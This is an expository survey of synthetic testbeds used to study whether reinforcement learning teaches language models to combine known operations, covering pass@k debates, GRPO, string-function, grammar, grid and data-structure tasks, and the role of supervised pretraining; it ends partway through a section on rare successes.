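# Synthetic testbeds for studying how reinforcement learning teaches language models to combine known operations

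## What these testbeds are and the question they were built to answer

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. AI companies rely on it to make models better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer. Synthetic testbeds are small, artificial sets of tasks for studying what this training does to a model. Researchers first teach a model a fixed set of simple operations, such as sorting the letters of a string or adding two numbers. They then reward the model for combining some of those operations correctly, and test it on combinations it never trained on.

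The testbeds were built to address a disagreement about what RL adds to a language model. Before RL begins, the model has been pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it may have picked up many skills along the way. Some researchers think RL can add new skills to these, while others think it mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

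### The case for reweighting

Part of the optimism about RL comes from game-playing programs, which used it to discover strategies in Go without human instruction. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether language models do anything comparable. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

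pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model as pretraining left it) solves each one 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is then 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If RL raises the first problem's solve rate to 80% and lowers the second's to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%. But pass@100 falls from about 99% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

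Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. They compared RL-trained versions of the open models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with their base versions on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME24, a set of American competition problems from 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could.

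Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods make correct solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. This is also called distribution sharpening, which *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes as concentrating probability on reasoning that the base model could already produce. Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model stayed well above its base model along the pass@k curve.

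A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning on the grade-school problems that the base model rarely got right, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, so guessing does not explain much. Their claim that the base model was already likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions is less well supported, because that analysis covers only two competition problems with 16 answers each. Also, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows whenever p is above zero, so even random typing would solve any problem given enough attempts. Saying that a skill was already in the base model is therefore meaningful only for a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this and point out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 samples.

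Other work suggests the same. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that RL improved the majority vote over K answers but left pass@K unchanged. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model solved each of them within 64 samples. However, these problems are easy for a model that specialises in mathematics, and the paper acknowledges that longer RL training can modestly improve reasoning.

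A result from October 2026 shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but replaced its token (a word or piece of a word) with the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the accuracy that RL had added. The result fits the reweighting view because the base model wrote the other 96%, but knowing which few decisions to change, and how, could also be called a skill. Zhang and colleagues describe the question as still debated.

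Other studies support the view that RL teaches new skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that RL on an arithmetic puzzle generalized to solution structures absent from training. They argue that pass@k alone would not reveal this. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can teach a model to combine old skills into new ones, provided that the reward encourages it to combine them.

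### Why ordinary benchmarks leave the question open

Researchers can call a skill new only if they know the model lacked it before, and nobody knows that about a model pretrained on a large share of the internet. A base model that solves a competition problem once in 200 attempts may have worked out the solution from simpler pieces or partly recalled a similar problem from a web page, and pass@k is the same either way.

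Benchmark scores also depend on many things at once. A competition problem calls for algebra, careful reading, accurate arithmetic and a sensible plan, so a model that gets much better at planning will gain little if it still makes arithmetic errors. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with skill. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin every answer with "Alright", as the RL-trained model habitually did, this change alone produced 35% of the gain from RL.

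Test problems can also leak into the training data. Before running their experiment, Zhang and colleagues had to delete problems from a widely used public RL training set because those problems duplicated questions in the 2022 and 2023 competitions, which were part of their test.

Yuan and colleagues also criticize the choice of tasks. If the base model can already solve most of a benchmark given a few dozen attempts, it needs to learn little from RL except reliability. The studies that found only reweighting may therefore have used tasks that required nothing more. Testing this conjecture requires a task where the experimenter knows what the model could do before RL.

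### Building the skills in by hand

The testbeds supply such a task. Researchers first choose a set of atomic operations, each a defined transformation that the testbed treats as one step, and teach them to the model directly. They then train the model with RL on some compositions, which are tasks that need several atomic operations, with the output of one feeding another. Finally, they test the model on held-out compositions, which they kept out of training. Since the researchers taught the operations themselves, they can check that the starting model (the model just before RL begins) knows each one. A program generates the problems, so researchers can give the operations meaningless names that occur in no pretraining text and sort the test by depth, the number of atomic operations in a composition. This control is limited, because a model that has read a lot of computer code has seen many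 nested functions, whatever their names were.

The string-function study by Yuan and colleagues is the simplest example of this design. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, first learns what 25 string functions do, each given an uninformative label such as func_16. RL then rewards the model for correctly predicting the output of compositions like func_2(func_16(x)). The tests use functions that the model never saw composed during RL, nested to the same depth as in RL or deeper.

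Holding out combinations is a much older idea than RL for language models. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" that a neural network must translate into sequences of actions. With a random split between training and test, the best network scored 99.8%. When the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. Scores also depended heavily on which command was held out of combinations. When a network was trained on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk" and "run" in every kind of combination, it got at most 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, apparently because many other training commands include the action of turning left.

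Researchers later tried to make that choice less arbitrary. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed splitting the data so that the basic elements are about equally common in training and test, while the ways of combining them differ as much as possible. They applied this rule to SCAN and to CFQ, their own set of about 239,000 questions about films, people and companies. All three types of network they tried failed to generalise, and accuracy fell as the combinations in training and test grew more different. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) tested networks on translating English sentences into logical formulas, with nested phrases up to depth 2 in training and from 3 to 12 in the test. Accuracy was 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on new combinations. *ReCOGS* (2023) argued that incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas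 had a large effect on scores. If so, some of the failures were due to notation, and the same problem could affect any artificial task, including the string functions.

Yuan and colleagues take their idea of a new skill from psychology. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) proposed that people start with facts about a task, which they interpret slowly, step by step, and that practice compiles these facts into procedures. Part of this process, which Anderson also calls composition, collapses a series of steps into one. Someone dialling a friend's number begins with one rule for the first digit and another for the next, merges them into a rule that dials both, and ends up with a rule that dials the whole number. The analogy supports the idea that a combination of old skills can be a new skill. It is limited, though, because Anderson's finished rule dials only one friend's number,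 while the testbeds measure something close to the opposite, the ability to combine operations in pairings that the model has never practised.

### How the model learns from a reward

The networks in these older tests learned from correct outputs that the researchers supplied. Language models can learn the same way through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to make each token of a worked solution more likely, given the problem. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes the solutions. Researchers sample many answers, discard those with a wrong final result, and run SFT on the rest.

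RL also starts from the model's own answers. Each complete answer sampled during training is called a rollout. The testbeds mostly use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RFT and RL can therefore work from the same information. A central difference in how they use it is that RFT discards wrong answers instead of learning from them.

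The usual RL method in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each problem the model produces a group of rollouts, and GRPO grades each one against the others. With r for the reward of a rollout, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage, A, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training reinforces correct rollouts more strongly when they are rarer. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87.

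When the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model then learns nothing from that problem. If training includes a separate penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, that penalty can still change the model. Yuan and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per problem, and filtered such problems out during training.

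If the starting model solves a certain composition 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, chance of containing at least one success. This is the model's pass@16. The model learns nothing from the other 85% of groups. If the starting model never solves a composition, RL with an outcome reward has no successes to reinforce, so the model can learn that composition, if at all, only by practising on easier ones.

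## Choosing the operations and the rules for combining them

Practising on easy compositions can only prepare a model for harder ones if the harder ones actually need more steps. A problem that chains three functions may be labelled depth 3, but a model can solve it with fewer steps if one function leaves the string unchanged or two cancel out. Researchers try to prevent this through their choice of operations and combination rules. These choices also determine what kind of composition a testbed measures, such as applying two known functions in a stated order or working out which functions to apply.

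### What makes an operation usable

An operation must always give the same output for the same input, or the model could be right and still get no reward. One of the 25 functions in the study by Yuan and colleagues shuffles a string by a fixed rule, not at random as most programs would. For a four-letter string, it takes the first letter and then repeatedly takes the letter three places further along, wrapping round at the end, so "abcd" always becomes "adcb".

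In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on data structures, the standard ways that programs organise data. One of these is the heap, a tree of numbers with the smallest at the top. When a program removes the smallest number, another takes its place and moves down to its proper position. If the two numbers below it are equal, it could move down on either side, so the researchers added a tie-breaking rule.

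A program also has to check the answers, because there are too many for people to read. One pass through Yuan et al.'s 50,000 training problems, with 16 rollouts each, would produce 800,000 answers. Checking is easy when the answer is a short string and harder when it is a tree. He et al. ask for trees as flat lists of numbers where possible, and their checker accepts several ways of writing the same list. Scores fell when they required JSON, a strict data format, so scores on these tasks partly measure the ability to format answers correctly.

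Function names matter because a model could carry out a function called sort_chars without being taught it. Labels like func_2 prevent that, but the rest of the problem can still hint at what a function does. One of Yuan and colleagues' example prompts contains func_2(func_16(x), 3). The 3 shows that func_2 takes a number as well as a string, which only seven of the 25 functions do. A model that never learned func_2 could guess that it repeats or rotates the string three times, and might occasionally get the right answer, but not reliably.

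Operations should also be independent, meaning that none can be replaced by another or by a combination of others. This is the hardest condition to meet. Yuan and colleagues describe their atomic operations as impossible to break down further, but one of them, mirror_str, adds a reversed copy of a string to its end. The same testbed has operations for reversing a string and joining two strings, so mirroring is a composition of the two. The designer therefore partly decides which operations count as atomic. This is harmless if the model learned mirroring as one step, but it makes depth a less exact measure of difficulty than it appears to be.

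### Carrying out a given composition

Each problem in the string-function study is a short Python program with an input string, typically 3 to 10 characters long. The model must work out the result without writing code, and it can't see the functions' definitions while it learns to compose. If the program applies only func_16, which removes adjacent repeated letters, the input "tihess" should give "tihes".

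The order of the functions matters. Suppose one function sorts the letters and another removes adjacent repeats. Sorting "abca" gives "aabc", and removing repeats then gives "abc". In the reverse order, "abca" has no adjacent repeats to remove, so sorting gives "aabc". To get both problems right, a model must be able to compute both functions, apply the inner one first and pass its result to the outer one. The 25 functions make 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 ordered triples, so researchers can train on many combinations and keep many others for testing.

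This design separates composition from knowledge of the individual functions well. It is of little use for studying planning, because the nesting already gives the functions and their order. The new skill is just working from the inside out and keeping track of the intermediate strings.

The tasks in He et al. also state every step. The model gets a data structure and a sequence of insertions and deletions, and must give the final state. For example, given the list [1, 2, 3], it might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The testbed covers such lists, heaps, search trees, hashmaps (which store values under keys) and counting Bloom filters (which represent a set of items by a row of counters). In the mixed problems, a program picks an insertion 70% of the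 time and a deletion 30%, and ensures every deletion is possible.

The operations keep their ordinary names, and the rules are explained in the prompt. Any model trained on programming textbooks will already have seen most of these structures, so this testbed can't show that a model learned an operation from scratch, but its tasks are closer to real programming than func_16 is. It is better suited to testing whether practice on single operations helps with long sequences of them.

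Two features of the design complicate that comparison. First, in the multi-step problems, one parameter sets both the structure's initial size and the number of operations. A problem of length 30 applies 30 changes to a structure that started with 30 items, so it is harder than a problem of length 10 for two reasons. The single-operation problems grow only in size, which helps to separate the two effects. Second, some sequences don't need to be followed in order. Inserting an item into a counting Bloom filter adds one to certain counters, and deleting it subtracts one. As long as no counter would fall below zero, a model could add up the changes in any order and get the right answer.

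### Finding the composition

In other testbeds, the model has to choose which operations to use. In Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that Park and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both use, the model might get the numbers 95, 14 and 18 and have to find that 95 + 18 − 14 gives the target, 99.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a testbed of this kind from an artificial grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into any of one to three strings of two to six letters, and no two letters share a string. A contraction reverses an expansion, so if b can expand into dff, then dff can contract to b. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on random chains of these steps and nothing else, which removes the uncertainty about pretraining that affects every testbed built on an existing language model.

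During RL, the model gets a long word and must contract it to a single target letter, writing out the word before and after each step. A given string can contract to only one letter, but the model still has to choose where to contract. If ab contracts to c and bd contracts to e, then abd can become either cd or ae, and perhaps only one leads to the target.

A program can check every step against the grammar. The simplest valid step, a primitive contraction, applies one rule. A macro contraction applies several rules in sequence in a single step. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go from bae to a without writing bc in between. A parallel contraction applies separate rules to different parts of the word at once, such as turning dffae into bc. Abdulsalam and colleagues classify any other step as spurious.

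Answers can be at most 256 tokens long, which favors shortcuts. On the harder problems, a solution that applies one rule at a time doesn't fit. Difficulty here depends on how far that solution exceeds the limit, so it differs from depth in the string task.

A model gets full reward if its steps are in the right format, each step starts from the word where the last one ended, and the final letter is correct. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are valid, so a model can earn it with a contraction that breaks the rules. The separate audit is meant to catch such contractions. The string task has no equivalent audit, since its reward depends only on the final string and the model explains its reasoning in ordinary prose.

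The grammar is closer than the string functions to what Anderson meant by composition, because the model merges steps it has practised into a single step. But the letters are arbitrary, and a macro contraction like bae to a always replaces the same string. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that a model might memorize the contractions that earned rewards. They therefore built a second task, in which the language model Qwen3-4B simplifies logic circuits and the variable names change from problem to problem. One shortcut replaces "X or (Y xor Y)" with X. Xor is true only when its two inputs differ, so "Y xor Y" is always false and can be dropped. A model that learned this shortcut as a fixed string would fail when the names changed.

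Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, used a discovery task closer to programming. Their 119 operations act on grids of coloured squares and include flips, rotations and changes of colour. They come from arc-dsl, a small programming language that Hodel wrote for the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles in which people or programs infer a rule from a few examples. The model is given grids from before and after a transformation and has to write a program that performs it. The program counts as correct only if it also works on grids the model wasn't given.

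A success in this testbed is more impressive than one in the string task, because the model had to infer the composition from evidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have misidentified the change in the grids, forgotten an operation, or passed one operation's output to another that doesn't accept that type of input. Another possible concern is that the model had already seen programs in this language. According to *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024), Hodel also wrote solutions to 400 ARC puzzles in it, and these could have been in a model's pretraining data. Any such exposure doesn't seem to have helped much, because Ma and Anand's base model solved none of the test problems before they fine-tuned it.

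### How the steps feed one another

Two compositions can have the same depth and still differ in how their steps connect. He and colleagues describe the connections with a dependency graph. Each node is one use of an operation, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second needs the first one's output. For a step v,

x_v = ψ_v(ℓ_v, outputs of the steps that feed v)

z_v = f_v(x_v)

Here ℓ_v is information from the problem, such as the number to insert. The function ψ_v combines ℓ_v with the earlier outputs to form the input x_v, and the operation f_v turns x_v into the output z_v. The last step's output is the answer.

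In the simplest graph, a single-skill chain, the model repeats one operation, such as inserting numbers into a tree one after another. The only new difficulty is length. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 55% of the time.

A multi-skill chain mixes operations, so the model also has to switch between them. He et al., for example, mix insertions and deletions. Most nested string functions are also multi-skill chains, in which each function takes the previous function's output string and perhaps a fixed extra argument.

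In a branch-and-merge graph, an output can feed several later steps and a step can need several earlier outputs. He and colleagues use the example of a segment tree, which divides a list of numbers in half repeatedly until each piece is a single number. For every piece, the model records its sum and the largest sum of any run that starts at its left end, of any run that ends at its right end, and of any run inside it. It then merges neighbouring pieces until it has these four values for the whole list.

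For example, the list 2, −3, 4 can be split into a left piece, 2, −3, and a right piece, 4. The left piece has the values −1, 2, −1 and 2, and the right piece's values are all 4. The sum of the whole list is −1 + 4 = 3. The best run from the left end also sums to 3, which is the larger of 2 (the left piece's best) and −1 + 4 (the whole left piece plus the right piece's best). The same reasoning gives 4 for the other two values. The model has to finish one piece, keep its four values available while it works on the other, and then combine the two sets of values. It can work on the pieces in either order, whereas a chain allows only one order.

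The difficulty of merging depends on the numbers. He and colleagues describe their generated integers as lying between 0 and 100. If that range also applies to the segment trees, no run can have a negative sum, so the best run is always the whole piece. All four values would then be equal, and a model could merge two pieces by adding two numbers. It would still have to keep track of the branches, but it would have much less to calculate.

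Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, treat these connections as something the model has to learn in their own right. They took 24 of the string functions and added ten routing mechanisms, which determine what each step receives. A composition is then a list of pairs, with one function and one routing mechanism for each step. If y_1, y_2 and so on are the outputs so far, ρ_t is the routing mechanism at step t and f_t is the function, then

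y_t = f_t(ρ_t(x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

Suppose the input x is "abca". Step 1 sorts it into "aabc", step 2 removes adjacent repeats to give "abc", and step 3 reverses its input. In an ordinary chain, step 3 receives "abc" and returns "cba". One of Kong and colleagues' routing mechanisms gives step 3 only the output of step 1, so the result is "cbaa". Another joins the outputs of steps 1 and 2 into "aabcabc", so the result is "cbacbaa". The three functions are the same in each case, so a model that knows them all can still get the answer wrong by sending the wrong string to step 3.

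With this design, researchers can remove one routing mechanism from training while keeping every function, or remove one function while keeping every routing mechanism. But the design also adds another way for a composition to need fewer operations than its nominal depth. For example, if step 3 is the last step and receives only the output of step 1, nothing uses the output of step 2, so the model needs only two operations even though the nominal depth is 3.

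### When a composition collapses

Ma and Anand's grid operations illustrate this problem. Flipping a grid with 1 2 in the top row and 3 4 in the bottom row left to right gives 2 1 over 4 3. Flipping that top to bottom gives 4 3 over 2 1. Rotating the original grid by half a turn gives the same result, and this rotation is one of the 119 operations. The two flips look like a composition of depth 2, but the model can solve the task with one operation.

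A composition is reducible if a shorter combination of the available operations gives the same result, and irreducible otherwise. Changing the colours of a grid and then rotating it is irreducible, because no single operation in the language does both.

Ma and Anand require two kinds of irreducibility. Structural irreducibility means that no shallower program gives the same outputs on a pool of validation grids. Observational irreducibility means that no shallower program fits all the examples the model sees. A problem can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose the program changes red squares to blue and then rotates the grid by half a turn, but every example grid looks the same upside down. The colour change alone then explains the examples, and the model has no evidence of the rotation.

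They use several filters to enforce this. One blocks pairs of operations known to collapse. Another detects chains of rotations and reflections, which always collapse into a single rotation or reflection, or into no change. A third runs each program and compares its behaviour with that of tens of thousands of shallower programs. Ma and Anand also choose the example grids adversarially to rule out shorter explanations.

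An audit found that less than 1.5% of the problems still had a shortcut, but in one of Ma and Anand's control experiments, 6% of the supposedly clean training problems had examples that a shallower program could fit. Checking for shallower programs also becomes harder as depth increases. A program of depth 2 need only be compared with single operations, while for depth 4 there are up to 119³, or about 1.7 million, chains of three operations to consider. The type rules exclude many of these, but a search of tens of thousands of programs could easily miss some of the rest.

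### Checking the string functions

Yuan and colleagues published the code for all 25 of their functions, so readers can check them for the same problem. When the input is a single lowercase word, several of the functions either do the same thing as another function or leave the word unchanged. The table assumes that any number a function takes is at least 1.

| Function | Effect on a single lowercase word |
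|---|---|
| loop_concat | Same as repeat_str |
| while_rotate | Same as rotate_str |
| recursive_interlace | Same as interlace_str |
| backchain_palindrome | Same as mirror_str, unless the word is already a palindrome |
| backchain_add_digit | Same as using add_suffix to add "1" |
| reverse_words | None, because there is only one word |
| loop_filter_nonalpha | None, because every character is a letter |
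| verify_even_length | None if the length is even; otherwise removes the last letter |

The two functions in each of the first three pairs also give identical outputs on longer or stranger strings, because they are the same operation written in two ways. For instance, repeat_str multiplies a string by a number, while loop_concat adds copies of it one at a time. Once the model starts learning to compose, it is not shown the code for either function, so it cannot see this difference in how they work.

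Duplicate functions weaken tests on functions that the model never composed during RL. If repeat_str is in the training group and its duplicate loop_concat is in the test group, the model has already practised composing the supposedly new operation under another name. The test would still measure whether the model remembers what the new name means.

Idle functions make problems shallower. If a program chose evenly among the 25 functions, the first one applied to a lowercase word would be reverse_words or loop_filter_nonalpha 8% of the time. A depth-2 problem that starts this way is effectively a depth-1 problem, because a model can solve it by applying only the outer function. An error of this size couldn't produce a large improvement by itself, but it matters when a model's score is only a few per cent.

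Some pairs collapse even though both functions do something. Sorting erases the effect of any reversal, rotation or shuffle that came before it. Replacing vowels with digits and then removing everything that isn't a letter turns "cat" into "c1t" and then "ct", which is what remove_vowels does in one step. These collapses are less damaging here than in the grid task, where the model has to find a program and can get the reward by submitting the shorter one. In the string task the model doesn't choose the program, so a collapse mostly helps it when skipping a step leaves the answer unchanged. A model can safely skip a reversal before a sort, but it will get the wrong answer if it skips one of two reversals.

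In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the list to 21 functions by removing those that duplicated another function or left most inputs unchanged. Dropping reverse_words and one function from each identical pair would give the same count. They then kept a chain only if every function in it changed the final answer, which excludes chains with idle steps and chains that sort after a reversal.

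That rule is weaker than irreducibility. One of Shin and colleagues' examples shifts each letter three places along the alphabet twice, turning "binq" into "elqt" and then "hotw". Both steps change the answer, but together they equal a single shift of six places. Whether this counts as reducible depends on the testbed. Shin and colleagues' functions have fixed settings, so their model has no operation that shifts by six. Yuan and colleagues' shift function takes the number of places as an argument, so in their testbed a single call can replace both steps.

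Shin and colleagues also discard any chain in which a string becomes empty or grows beyond 96 characters. One of the published functions puts each character inside double angle brackets, which makes a string five times as long, so applying it twice to a ten-letter word produces 250 characters. A model that can compose the functions may still fail on such a problem by miscounting the brackets. Without a limit on length, deeper problems will tend to contain longer strings, and a drop in accuracy with depth will be partly due to the extra copying.

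## Teaching the operations before reinforcement learning

Researchers usually teach the operations by supervised fine-tuning before RL. What they teach strongly affects the result, partly because it changes how often the starting model gets a composition right.

### The first stage of the string-function study

Yuan and colleagues began with 50,000 problems that each apply one randomly chosen function to a short string. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each problem with the function's Python code and sampled ten answers, including the reasoning. They discarded the wrong answers. They also discarded every problem it got right all ten times, so that training would concentrate on problems the model found harder. This left about 116,000 of the 500,000 answers.

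The researchers then deleted the code from every prompt and fine-tuned the model on what remained. A training item might ask for the output of func_16 on "tihess" without explaining the function, then give a worked solution that ends in "tihes".

Deleting the code matters because the model could already follow code in a prompt. If the code had stayed, the model could have read it instead of learning what func_16 does. Without the code, it can predict the worked solution well only if it remembers that func_16 removes adjacent repeats. The RL prompts hide the code too, so a model that hadn't learned the functions would fail at compositions even if it knew how to combine functions.

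This stage covers all 25 functions, including those excluded from the compositions used in RL. Later tests use the excluded functions, and a failure on those tests would be hard to interpret if the model had never learned them.

The filter on easy problems may have unintentionally given the model the least practice with the names of the simplest functions. The filter measures how hard a function is to apply when the code is visible, but the fine-tuning is supposed to teach the model what each name means. Adding a prefix to a string is very easy with the code in view, so the model probably got many of these problems right ten times out of ten, and the filter would have removed them.

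### Why the starting model must sometimes succeed

A model can compute each function separately and still almost never compose them correctly. At a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success to learn from, and at 0.1% only about 1.6% do. One pass through 50,000 problems would then yield about 7,400 groups with a success at the 1% rate, 800 at 0.1%, and eight at 0.001%.

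The string-function study avoided this problem by rewarding compositions of only two functions. The starting model could already solve a good share of these compositions when given many attempts.

Kong and colleagues worked out how rewards can turn an occasional success into a reliable one. They consider a single choice that the model makes within a rollout, such as sending the output of step 1 to step 3. Let p be the fraction of rollouts that contain this choice. The reward gap is the success rate of rollouts with the choice minus the success rate of rollouts without it. If p is above 0 and below 1, and the gap is positive, the choice is more common among rewarded rollouts than among all rollouts. By Bayes' rule, the increase is

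gain = p(1 − p) × reward gap / overall success rate

Suppose the model sends the right string to step 3 in 10% of its rollouts. It gets the answer right in 50% of those rollouts and 2% of the others. The reward gap is then 0.48, and the overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 6.8%. The gain is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.48 / 0.068, or about 0.64. The right choice appears in 10% of all rollouts but about 74% of the rewarded ones, so reinforcing those will make it much more common.

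If the model made the right choice in only 0.1% of rollouts, with the same two success rates, the choice would appear in about 2.4% of the rewarded rollouts, a 24-fold increase. Nearly all the reward would still go to rollouts that reached the answer some other way. The formula also describes an average over many rollouts, and most groups of 16 would not contain the right choice at all. If the model never makes the right choice, p and the gain are both zero.

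The gain is also zero when a choice doesn't affect the reward, so problems with idle steps don't discourage a model from ignoring functions.

The formula is about which rollouts earn a reward. Rejection fine-tuning trains on exactly those rollouts, so the formula doesn't explain why RL might work better than other methods.

### What the starting model should know

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) varied what the starting model knew and kept the RL the same. Their questions require a model to combine facts it has memorised with facts in the prompt. In one, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a publication's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who the business partner is. The people are invented, so the model can't have read about them in pretraining, but the relations between them, such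 as spouse or employer, are ordinary.

The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to answer some questions from memory alone and others from the prompt alone. For comparison, they made versions that learned only one of these skills. They also made versions trained directly on 10% or 20% of the mixed questions, which need both skills. They then trained every version with the same RL on 12,800 mixed questions.

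RL greatly improved only the version that had learned both skills separately. That version's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% on chains of relations that occurred in the mixed training questions, from 28% to 61% on new chains of familiar relations, and from 24% to 51% on chains with a relation absent from all the training questions.

The versions that had trained on mixed questions barely improved, although they began RL with similar scores. The starting success rate therefore doesn't fully determine what RL can add. Perhaps these versions first succeeded by remembering whole chains of relations. Rewarding those successes would then have strengthened that memory and done little for the separate skills.

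The pass@k results fit this explanation. When the model had learned the skills separately, RL kept its lead even at 512 attempts. When the model had trained on mixed questions, the lead had almost vanished by 32 attempts, as in the benchmark results of Yue and colleagues.

Still, the word "prerequisite" in the title is too strong. The table shows percentage accuracy after RL for two models with each kind of preparation. The Qwen figures are averages of three runs.

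| Model | Supervised training before RL | Chains from training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Separate skills | 83.1 | 66.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mixed questions | 80.3 | 67.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Separate skills | 74.9 | 58.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mixed questions | 83.8 | 71.5 | 17.1 |

New chains of familiar relations are the closest equivalent to new compositions of known string functions. On these, learning the skills separately gave Qwen no advantage and left Llama almost 13 points behind. It clearly helped on questions with a new relation, but even there RL wasn't essential, because supervised training on all three kinds of question together reached 43% without it.

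Each of the separate skills also involves several operations, since the memory-only and prompt-only questions chain two to five facts. The model had therefore practised following a chain before RL began, but it hadn't practised switching between memory and the prompt within a chain.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how long supervised training should last by starting RL from four points in it. RL worked poorly after 1,000 supervised steps and much better after 2,000, although the starting model's accuracy on mixed questions had improved only moderately. Results peaked at about 3,000 steps. Another 1,000 steps brought no significant gain and did no harm, even though the model had nearly memorised its training data by then. A researcher who judged readiness for RL by the starting model's accuracy on mixed questions could easily have stopped supervised training too early.

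Models handle new compositions less well after RL if supervised training leaves out some of the operations. Kong and colleagues divided 131,000 string compositions of depths 2 and 3 between supervised training and RL in two ways. The supervised part covered every function in one version and omitted four in the other, while RL used every function in both. After RL, accuracy on new depth-3 compositions was 0.55 with full coverage and 0.36 with the omission. Accuracy on compositions from training was 0.98 and 0.96, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

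The size of the loss suggests that RL recovered only a little of what the supervised stage left out. If the 24 functions are equally common, about 42% of depth-3 compositions contain at least one of the four omitted functions. A model that failed all of these and matched the fully taught model on the rest would score about 0.32. The same calculation for depth 2 gives 0.47, compared with a measured score of 0.52.

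Kong and colleagues also compared supervised training on single functions with training on compositions of two and three functions. Training on compositions led to better results on new problems, and even on single functions. They think worked compositions help because they show how the operations fit together. But a depth-3 solution also covers three functions, so the same number of solutions gives more practice with each function, which could explain part of the advantage.

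Abdulsalam and colleagues used their artificial grammar to separate the amount of practice from its arrangement. They varied how strongly the random training chains favour contractions over expansions. At each step, the program that generates the chains lists the valid moves and multiplies the weight of every contraction by a number, ρ. If three expansions and one contraction are available with equal initial weights, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4.

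A higher ρ makes contractions more frequent and more likely to follow one another. Either change could help with the RL task, which consists of one contraction after another. The researchers therefore generated a control set of chains in which contractions were about as common as at ρ = 2 but followed one another less often.

Higher values of ρ led to earlier and more frequent shortcuts (macro and parallel contractions) during RL. The network trained on the control chains behaved much like the one trained at ρ = 1, which never reliably developed these shortcuts. Whether contractions appeared in sequence before RL therefore mattered more than how often they appeared.

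The experiment doesn't establish why the sequences help. A network that was rarely trained on one contraction following another may rarely finish an RL problem, so the control network might have fallen behind simply because it received fewer rewards.

### When successes are too rare

If the starting model never solves a composition, researchers can reward easier compositions first or raise its success rate before RL begins. Shin and colleagues take the second approach. In their method, compositional self-improvement, a model generates its own training answers for hard problems by solving the parts.

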